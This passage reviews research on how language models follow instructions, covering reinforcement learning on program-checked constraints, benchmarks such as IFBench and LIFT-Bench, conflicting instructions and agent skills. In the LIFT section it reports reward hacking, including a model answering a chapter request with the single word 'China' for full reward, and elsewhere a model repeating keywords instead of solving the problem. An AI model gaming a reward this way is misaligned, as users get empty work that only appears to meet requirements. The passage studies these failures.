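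IFTrain and IFBench overlap more than their makers intended. One constraint, which puts a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, has the same wording in both. Others are very similar. IFTrain requires one palindrome and IFBench requires ten, and IFTrain forbids repeating any word while IFBench limits the number of repeats. These examples all belong to IFBench's "words" category, where RL produced the largest gain, from 7.0% to 48.1%, so some of the improvement probably came from practice on similar constraints. But the score on IFBench's format constraints also rose, from 35.2% to 64.3%, and few of those have such close counterparts in IFTrain.

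### What helps the training transfer

Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Developers have since adopted similar methods. *Rufus-Air* describes an RL stage with two to six constraints per prompt, in which a language model writes both the combinations of constraints and the programs that check them.

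Training on a greater variety of constraints also helped. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus between five and 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest when training included all of IFEval's types, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many of those types were included.

Models can do worse on a familiar constraint when its numbers change. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test's range scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better. The models had evidently learned something about particular values as well as the general rule.

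The researchers also removed whole categories of constraint from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints made little difference. That small difference is weak evidence of transfer to unseen categories, because the model had less to learn about format and letter case. Before RL, it already scored 94.2% on format and 82.9% on letter case, compared with 68.6% on length.

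RL's advantage over preference training is clear on familiar constraints but not on new ones. The researchers compared GRPO with DPO trained on pairs of passing and failing responses, using the same prompts and checking programs for both. When both started from the SFT model, GRPO scored 85.8% on IFEval and DPO 76.9%. On IFBench they scored 28.6% and 25.2%, a difference well within the sampling error of a 300-prompt test. When both started from the model already trained on preferences, the IFBench gap was only 1.3 points. GRPO scored 30.6% from that starting point, far below the 44.6% in the main results, so the size of the gain depends on details that this comparison doesn't isolate.

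Models didn't need instruction tuning to learn to satisfy constraints. The researchers applied the same RL directly to base models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for Tülu 3, which has the same base model but had gone through SFT and preference training. Qwen2.5 7B reached 53.7% from its base model and 45.9% from its instruct model. The base models could also write responses five times as long during training, so the longer reasoning may explain their lead. Skipping the earlier stages left the Qwen model much weaker on other benchmarks, with scores of 1.1% on AlpacaEval and 15.3% on GSM8K.

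### Constraints that trial and error does not reach

RL can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, and simply adding up the rewards for each constraint makes this limitation worse. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, found that compliance with easy constraints improved consistently during training, while compliance with some of the hardest barely improved. A simple sum gives the same reward for including a keyword as for satisfying a difficult length rule, so a model can raise its reward fastest by perfecting its compliance with the easy constraints.

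They tried two remedies. Before RL, they identified the types that the model satisfied less than half the time and collected up to 100 successful responses for each, about 900 in all. If the model never succeeded, they added a line to the prompt telling it to concentrate on that constraint first. They then fine-tuned the model once on these responses. During RL, they replaced the simple sum with a reward that gives more credit for rare successes:

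$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_j\left(1-\frac{n_j}{K}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of constraints in the prompt, $M_j$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $n_j$ is the number of the model's $K$ responses that meet it. If 12 of 16 responses include the keyword and 2 obey the length rule, a response earns 0.25 for including the keyword and 0.875 for obeying the length rule, before averaging. A further term rewards responses that meet pairs of constraints the model rarely meets together. The table shows IFBench scores under strict scoring.

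| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 18.5% | 27.7% |
| RL with the simple sum | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Brief SFT, then RL with the simple sum | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| Brief SFT, then RL with the new reward | 44.3% | 48.4% |

The brief SFT stage raised both models' scores by about four points. A gain that small is uncertain on 300 prompts, but it suggests that SFT on a few hundred of a model's own successes can help it with other kinds of constraint, which we wouldn't expect on the memorisation view. Collecting 500 examples per type generally worked less well than collecting 100.

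One category stayed at 0% in every version. It included instructions to copy the text between two character positions, such as the 13th and the 43rd. If none of a model's attempts succeeds, neither remedy has anything to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure whether the responses still answered the request, which matters because the same kind of training can make answers much worse.

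### Meeting the constraint at the expense of the task

RL on constraints cut Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. One prompt posed a business problem about the price of flowers and required the response to include certain keywords and be at least 972 words long. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never worked on the problem. GPT-4.1 also scored the trained model lower than the model it started from when judging how well responses answered the requests with the constraints removed.

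Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model that scores general quality. A response that met at least some of its constraints gained an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold, and lost half a point if it wasn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, and the IFEval score was still 86.1%. But the IFBench score fell to 30%, only about five points above its level before RL, so most of the improvement on new constraints was lost.

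Yoon and colleagues found that training lowered answer quality even when the model could already meet the constraints. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on a ten-point scale when training turned a failed response into one that met its constraints, and by 1.26 points when the model met them both before and after training. Their remedy for this problem is to keep answers likely given the request alone.

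The ordinary reward also did not reliably improve performance on broader tests. In five model set-ups, Yoon and colleagues used three tests that score responses against checklists, giving 45 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point. RL on constraints improved the score in 14 of them with the ordinary reward and in 40 with their own. The ordinary reward beat theirs in only four cases, all on format requirements, which were closest to the training data. They also tried strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model with the ordinary reward, which is the standard way to limit such damage. For Qwen3 1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve answer quality left the IFBench score almost unchanged (22.2% to 23.0%), while their reward reached 28.8% at about the same quality.

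### Does general ability bring instruction following with it?

IFBench scores have risen sharply since 2025. In May 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was within three points of the top model on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability.

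Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis argued that other training rarely improves a model's ability to follow complex instructions. Developers put much of their effort into coding and tool use, which overlap little with that ability. Scores cluster by developer, which supports his argument because it suggests that they depend on how each company trains its models as well as on how capable the models are.

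The low Claude scores may not reflect how well those models follow constraints in general. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduced another program-checked test, which uses other types of constraint and puts up to 12 in a prompt. On that test, Claude Opus 4.7 met every constraint in 49.6% of prompts, the second-best result of 15 models, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 24.1%. On IFBench, a preview version of Flash-Lite had scored 77.2%, far above Opus. If two such tests can rank two models in opposite orders, "instruction following" is probably not a single ability that either test can measure on its own.

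Ai2's report also presented IFBench as a test that models had not yet saturated. Within weeks, in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its index because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. By late November, Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. The record had risen by the equivalent of about one prompt in 300 over six months.

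The rise in IFBench scores since 2025 shows that developers can train models to do well on the benchmark, but not that the models can now follow any new constraint. IFBench's constraints, checking programs and related training set are all public, so models may be overfitting to its constraints, as they did to IFEval's. Testing whether the ability is general would require another set of constraints that developers haven't seen.

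### Many constraints at once

People often combine requirements, and a model that usually meets each one may still rarely meet them all. Vasileva used 36 types of constraint, all checked by programs, in prompts with one to 12 constraints. Averaged over the 15 models, the share of individual constraints met fell gradually as the number in the prompt, $k$, increased:

$$p_k \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

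When given eight constraints, models met about 41% of them but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven constraints it satisfied all of them in fewer than half of prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so most of the collapse comes from multiplying probabilities rather than from constraints interfering with one another. The clearest exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences, where one mistake breaks several rules. Multiplying the average success rate, however, gives too low an estimate. A model with a 41% chance of meeting each of eight constraints would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, at least partly because the average combines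 strong models with weak ones and easy prompts with hard ones.

A few of the model scores may be unreliable. Models had to put their answers inside special tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, which could include reasoning that wasn't part of the answer. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also left out the tags, but less often.

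Planning before writing didn't raise the number of constraints models could handle. Checking and revising a response, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by only one or two. Vasileva concludes that developers have to make models more reliable on each constraint, because choosing or rearranging the constraints doesn't solve the problem.

The number of constraints a model can follow depends on their type. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used about the simplest instruction possible, replacing one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could apply 37 or 38 such rules with 95% accuracy, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. Kutomanov also describes a 2025 test, IFScale, that required up to 500 particular words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. But in a study of prompts with 10 to 160 varied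 rules, almost every response broke at least one rule once there were 80. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports that nearly all models did distinctly worse above 15 constraints.

Judge models can hide this decline. *When Instructions Multiply* tested up to ten IFEval constraints in a prompt. With ten constraints, according to Kutomanov, the success rate was 65.7% when a judge model scored the responses and 21.3% when a program did.

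### Constraints on sections and on whole documents

In long documents, requirements often apply to only one part. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at AI21 Labs present LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 tasks that require a model to write a document. In most tasks, the prompt gives an outline and attaches constraints to particular sections, such as writing one section in German or using a keyword three times in another. The rest have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document. Programs check some constraints, and a judge model checks others, including what each section must discuss. The score is an average that gives credit for partial success.

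| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5's score of 0.96 is compatible with its difficulty meeting seven constraints at once on Vasileva's test. A model that met each of a document's 20 constraints with an independent probability of 96% would meet all 20 only 44% of the time.

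Adding constraints hurt weak models much more than strong ones. On short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 with the fewest constraints to 0.93 with the most, while GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.71 to 0.47. When Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document, each step up lowered the section's score by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

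Leading models did much worse when constraints applied to the whole document rather than to individual sections, even though the whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints. Among tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one of the models compared still scored significantly lower on the whole-document tasks. Following a rule throughout a long text may be harder. But GPT-5 nano tied with GPT-5.5 on the whole-document tasks, which suggests that something besides ability affects the scores. Some of these tasks may contain contradictory constraints, since the software that generates them doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict.

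### A reward that includes the content

The same team made a training set, LIFT-Train, in which much of the reward depends on covering the requested content. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on either LIFT-Train or IFTrain and compared the results.

| Test | Before RL | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
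| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each of the two training sets mainly improved scores on tests built from similar constraints. A 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench came with a gain of less than one point on IFBench. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that only LIFT-Train improved scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither training set, but those gains were also less than one point. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that practice on constraints teaches a general skill.

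Training transferred more between the two kinds of LIFT task. The team trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, only on tasks with sections, and its score on tasks without them rose from 0.604 to 0.805. Training on both kinds raised it to 0.896. The tasks share topics and types of constraint, so the model had to adapt more to a new arrangement than to new requirements.

LIFT-Train's clearer advantage was in preventing reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. During training on IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, using no word more than four times, the model answered with the single word "China" and received full reward.

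With LIFT-Train, the median response stayed between 389 and 534 words, and none of the high-reward responses was that short. A version without outlines, whose prompts looked more like IFTrain's, also avoided the collapse. This suggests that the content requirements in the reward prevented it, although the topics still differed from IFTrain's. The reward depends on the accuracy of its judge, whose F1 score against human labels was 0.73, averaged over responses that met and missed a requirement. The judge approved 45 of the 78 responses that people had marked as failures, so longer training might teach a model to exploit those errors.

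### Which constraints remain hard

Models are better at including or avoiding something than at counting or keeping track of it. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o almost always complied when the single constraint was to include a title or avoid commas, and it included required keywords 98% of the time. It wrote the right number of sentences 73% of the time and met requirements for how often a specific character appeared 62% of the time.

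Newer models show a similar pattern. Across all prompts in Vasileva's test, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time, but only 13% of responses correctly included a sentence that stated its own length in words. As constraints were added, success on structural requirements, such as an exact number of sentences or paragraphs, also fell about twice as fast as success on requirements about particular words or letters. Near-misses were common on the constraints where success fell fastest, which suggests that models interpreted these rules correctly but failed to keep track of them while writing.

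Some of these weaknesses remain after RL. After training on constraints, Tülu 3 8B still satisfied only 36.7% of IFBench's sentence constraints, such as making each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last.

On LIFT-Bench, the leading models were close to perfect at following the outline, covering the required content and using the right number of emojis. Their scores varied more on tables, lists, code and letter case. Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on code, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

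## Which prompts and conversations make instruction following fail?

A model may meet a requirement in one prompt and miss it in another because the wording is unfamiliar, or because the instruction conflicts with another instruction or with how the model usually responds. The model may also stop following an instruction over the course of a conversation or a long task. Some of these failures seem to come from what the training examples contained, and others from limits on what the model can do.

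### Rewording

Early instruction-tuned models did worse when instructions were phrased in unfamiliar ways. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared instructions from the models' tuning data with new ones that graduate students wrote for familiar kinds of task. Across five models, including two versions of Flan-T5, the new phrasing lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Most models lost less than a point on MMLU, but two Alpaca models lost 14 to 16 points when sorting texts into categories.

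The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 performed better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction in new words, as long as both asked for the same kind of output. It apparently relied on familiar phrasing, as the memorisation view predicts. Larger versions of Flan-T5 were no less sensitive to new wording than smaller ones.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 newer models on every IFEval prompt and nine variants of each. Three variants reword the request, three add another requirement that doesn't count towards the score, and three change a detail, such as replacing "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but only 78.4% when it had to pass the original and all nine variants.

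That drop overstates the effect of wording, because six of the nine variants change more than the wording. Requiring ten successes also makes any test harder. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time.

The reworded prompts alone give a cleaner measure of sensitivity to phrasing. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, so it failed at least one rewording in about 6% of the cases where it had passed the original. For a late 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the figure was 21%. Newer models are evidently much less sensitive to phrasing. Small changes to the requirement itself can still cause failures, at least in smaller models. For example, Qwen3-8B sometimes met a limit of 600 words but failed when the limit was 610.

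Dong and colleagues also tried to predict failures before the model wrote anything. The model's stated confidence predicted them hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt did better. Given one prompt that the model would follow and one that it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly about 76% of the time. This counts against Rocchetti and Ferrara's conclusion that models don't plan compliance in advance, although the probe may only have learned to recognise harder prompts.

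Tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered its reliability across the ten versions. Tuning it on extra variants of IFEval prompts steadily raised its reliability to above 45%. However, the researchers had removed only exact copies of the test prompts from this data, so the model was trained on requests very similar to those in the test.

Generating several responses and using a program to pick one that passed was more effective. With three attempts at each prompt, Qwen3-4B beat the best open model with one attempt. This works only when a program can check the requirement.

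### Training on noisy instructions

If models rely too much on familiar wording, training them on damaged instructions might make them more tolerant of unfamiliar wording. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on about 123,000 examples. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in a share of the instructions that ranged from none to all. For example, "Translate the sentence into French" might become "Translate sentence French".

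Training on noisy instructions produced mostly small gains. When every test instruction contained noise, Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.8% on MMLU after training on only noisy instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. The other three models gained half a point or less.

On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the base Qwen2.5 7B model scored 54.9% with noise in every test instruction. The model tuned on clean instructions scored 50.6%, and the model tuned on half-noisy instructions scored 54.8%. Clean tuning made the model less tolerant of noise, and noisy tuning avoided this loss. The paper's mathematics results are hard to interpret, because scores collapsed when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy and then rose as the share of noisy instructions increased.

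In another experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled the words in every training instruction. Llama 3.1 8B then did about as well on normally worded BBH tasks as after ordinary tuning (62.3% and 60.9%). This fits the earlier finding that models can learn to answer requests by training on responses alone. However, the BBH prompts contained worked examples, which would have shown the model what to do even if it had learned little from the instructions.

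### Instructions that go against habit

A model can appear to follow a rule when it would have done the same thing anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate instruction following from default behaviour in coding tasks. They ran nine models without the rules, then used those runs and their own annotations to label each rule as matching the default, opposing it or neither. They then gave the rules to 12 frontier models.

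All 12 models scored lower on the rules that opposed the defaults, by 3.6 to 7.4 points relative to their overall scores. These rules supplied about half of the verdicts behind each overall score, so the gap between them and the other rules was about twice as large, roughly 12 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 85.9%, but also one of the largest gaps, so a model that follows rules better overall isn't necessarily less affected by its defaults.

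A judge model was involved in 87% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with only 62% of a small sample. But judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because it also appeared in all 12 models when Huang and colleagues used only verdicts from programs.

*Inverse IFEval*, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), tests models on instructions that reverse the conventions of typical tuning data. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullet points. Others ask for a set number of spelling mistakes, or for wrong answers to easy questions. The table shows scores on the English version.

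| Model | Overall | Unusual formatting | Deliberate mistakes in the text | Wrong answers on request | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7% | 68.4% | 88.4% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 72.7% | 83.7% | 75.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.2% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 90.3% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40.3% | 21.7% | 35.7% | 21.9% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34.4% | 30.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

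The researchers attribute these failures to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because annotators usually write correct, neatly structured answers. This is plausible, since Qwen3 235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth in this study, and a model that writes fluent prose can surely write ten pieces of advice without bullet points. But the study compared finished models without varying their training data, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages. If the explanation were right, Qwen should also struggle to write code without comments, since annotators favour them, but it did well on that task.

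### Forbidden words

Telling a model not to use a word sometimes fails, particularly when the word is the obvious answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected word. Rana also measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give that word if nobody had forbidden it. The chance of breaking the rule rose with $P_0$:

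$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

The formula gives about 6% for a word with a $P_0$ of 0.1 and 39% for one with 0.9. It describes the average well, but individual questions varied widely.

Rana found that when the model used a word it had been told not to use, the instruction had usually lowered the word's probability, but by too little. A popular explanation, that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, accounts for only a minority of failures. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. Among words that were very likely to begin with, it lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when the model followed the instruction and by only 0.19 when it didn't. The difference appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Replacing the activations there with those from a prompt without the instruction partly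 undid its effect.

This test used one small model and an unusually awkward request, since many of the questions have no other good one-word answer. Models do much better when they have alternatives. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying certain related words. Gemma 3 4B succeeded in up to 98.5% of its descriptions, compared with 34.0% when it wasn't told which words to avoid.

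In *Harness-IF*, models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade something or set a maximum, compared with 23.8% of the rules that required an action or set a minimum. Models can follow negative instructions, but they struggle to suppress an answer that pretraining has made very likely.

### Redefined words

Redefining a word also requires a model to override what it learned in pretraining. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered word pairs. For example, if "letter" now means "mouse", "The cat chased the tiny gray" should end with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

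After the prompt redefined "letter" as "mouse", adding a sentence that used "mouse" normally, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the model favour "mouse" again. The same sentence had almost no effect without the redefinition. The switch back may not be a mistake, because a reader could also conclude from the extra sentence that the writer was still calling mice "mice".

Formal problems leave less room for interpretation. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models on 30 logic and digital-circuit problems that redefined some operators and components. The models repeatedly went back to the standard meanings. Thirty problems are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they show that strong models still make this error.

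### Conflicting instructions

Developers and users may give a model incompatible instructions. In an example from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system prompt requires at least ten sentences, and the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. Even a model that can write either length needs a rule for deciding which instruction to follow.

*IHEval* (2025) gives the usual order of priority as system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and then tool output. It also measures how well a model does the underlying task, since a model that fails when instructions conflict may be unable to do the task at all. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that models didn't follow the order reliably even in simple cases, such as when one message required English and the other French. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that ordinary constraint tests such as IFEval miss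 these failures because they don't include conflicting messages from different roles.

Huang and colleagues ran a small experiment on which instructions models follow when two conflict. They gave nine older models four pairs of conflicting rules and moved each rule between five places in a coding agent's instructions. The models followed rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's message about equally often. They followed rules in tool descriptions less often, and rules in descriptions of skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) least often. On average, the models didn't favour the user's message, as they would have if they simply obeyed the latest instruction in the prompt. They also didn't put the system prompt ahead of the user's message, as the intended order requires.

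Pretraining text does little to teach a model to rank system messages above user messages, so it has to learn this order in later training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning dataset that contains both compatible and conflicting pairs of system and user messages. The compatible pairs matter because a model trained only on conflicts could get its rewards by ignoring the user.

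Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning in *IH-Challenge* to teach GPT-5-Mini the order of priority, generating new adversarial examples during training. The same priorities help a model ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of other abilities. Some of the tests resembled the training data, so the average probably overstates how well the training generalises. Still, a ten-point gain without a new base model suggests that many of these failures come from training rather than a lack of ability.

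### Long conversations

People often give an instruction once and expect it to hold for the rest of the conversation. A user might ask for answers without jargon and then, five questions later, get an answer full of it. MultiChallenge tests for this lapse in 69 of its 273 conversations, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). The others test whether the model remembers and uses information from earlier in the conversation, edits the right version of a text and stays consistent with itself.

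*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compares six models, and even the best, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B Instruct, scored only 43.6%. The conversations average only five turns and about 1,200 words, far less text than current models can process, so length limits don't explain the low scores. But the score combines four abilities, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from forgotten instructions.

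Models do better when the user openly changes an instruction partway through, one of the eight categories in *Inverse IFEval*. In English, o3 scored 84.6% and GPT-5 78.4%, compared with 59.3% for Qwen3 235B Instruct and 39.5% for DeepSeek V3. The category has only 54 English questions, so small differences mean little, but the range is wide enough to show that the stronger models handle these changes much better.

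Results on follow-up questions from Zhao and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues suggest that training examples probably account for part of the problem, but neither study involved keeping track of an instruction over many turns. The MultiChallenge and *Inverse IFEval* scores come from 2025 models, so they don't show how much newer models have improved.

### Agent tasks

Agents often need to do a job in a particular way. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) scored whether agents achieved the goal separately from whether they followed the instructions. They collected about 500 published skills and generated about 1,000 tasks from them. In one task, the agent had to repair a script that used an outdated command-line tool. The skill explained which new commands to use and how to log in. A working script met the goal, but to follow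 the instructions the agent had to use those exact commands.

Each model attempted the tasks with and without the skill. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Instructions: without skill | Instructions: with skill | Goal: with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 97.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 92.0 |
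| MiniMax 2.7 | 40.1 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.3 | 57.3 | 84.3 |

Kimi K2.6 was less than six points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on completing goals but 28 points behind on following instructions. A test that only checked whether the agent had finished the job would have missed most of this difference.

The scores without the skill show how often a model satisfies the instructions by default. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 had default scores within three points of each other, completed about the same share of goals and ran in the same agent software. With the skill, GLM closed 69% of the gap between its default score and a perfect instruction score, while Kimi closed only 22%. A difference in coding ability is unlikely to explain this. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suspect that the weaker models' training lacked relevant data.

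Kimi did better in *Harness-IF*, scoring 76.1%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas it was 21 points behind Gemini on the skills test. The rules in *Harness-IF* came from several sources, so Kimi may give particularly little weight to skill files, which also came last in the experiment on conflicting rules. If so, its low score on the skills test reflects where the instructions were as well as its general ability to follow them.

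The researchers work for Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all the work and may have favoured Anthropic's models, though GLM's high score suggests that any such bias wasn't decisive. The researchers also told the agents that the skill was relevant, so models might do worse in ordinary use, where they have to identify relevant skills themselves.

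The newest models were not always much better at following instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.3 points higher than Opus 4.7, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.6, compared with 78.2 for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports that targeted post-training raised scores by nine points for deciding whether to call a tool or reply in text, and by 12 points for choosing the right tool and supplying the required arguments. Scores for keeping values within set limits didn't improve, so the training mainly helped with the skills it targeted.

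### Other languages

Results from InstructGPT and from Harada and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning in English can carry over to other languages. How well it carries over depends partly on what the base model learned about the language during pretraining.

English no longer has a consistent advantage over other languages with plenty of training text. *Inverse IFEval* tests models on the same questions in English and Chinese. o3's scores in the two languages were within a point of each other. Claude 4 Opus did better in Chinese (73.8% to 67.2%), as did the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B (70.6% to 54.2%), while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did better in English (64.6% to 60.0%). Qwen's largest difference was on requests for wrong answers, where it scored 94.6% in Chinese and 58.4% in English. It could evidently follow such requests, which suggests the gap comes from its training examples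 more than from a missing ability.

Across the six models, MultiChallenge scores in Russian ranged from five points lower than in English to 2.6 points higher. Each score has a sampling margin of about six points, so these differences don't show that the models are better in either language.

Languages with little training text are a harder case. In the experiments that transferred tuning between versions of Llama, Malagasy examples helped much less than Turkish ones and left the model only about seven points above guessing on a translated version of MMLU. MMLU tests knowledge as well as instruction following, so the low score doesn't show that the model misunderstood the requests. But if a model can barely read a language after pretraining, a modest set of tuning examples is unlikely to fix that.

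## Does training models to reason weaken instruction following?

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, usually separated from the final response by special markers. Developers teach this through SFT on worked reasoning from a stronger model, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, or both. Neither method has to include instructions about what the answer should look like, and several studies in 2025 found that models trained this way followed such instructions less well. Most of that loss seems to come from leaving these instructions out of the training, although reasoning itself also makes some requirements harder to meet.

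### Maths problems with constraints

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems that range from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult competition. Each problem has one to three added constraints, such as a word limit, a required language or a fixed closing phrase, and a program checks whether the response meets them.

Even the best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of problems. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did so on 41.4%, slightly less than the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. The constraints also lowered maths accuracy. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3% with them.

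Low scores alone don't show that reasoning training weakened instruction following, so the researchers compared three instruct models with reasoning models that other developers had built from them by SFT. The table shows their IFEval scores.

| Instruct model | Reasoning model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1-32B | 81.0% | 58.0% |
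| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0% | 57.1% |

They also trained four base models on maths themselves. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | MathIF: all constraints met | Average on maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RL alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL alone, with a small reward for using reasoning markers | 14.5% | 24.8% |

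Maths performance improved and compliance fell, as the researchers report, but the fall is clear only for this model. The other three met all the constraints on 10% of problems or fewer to begin with, and any changes in their scores were within sampling error.

### Is the instruction too far from the answer?

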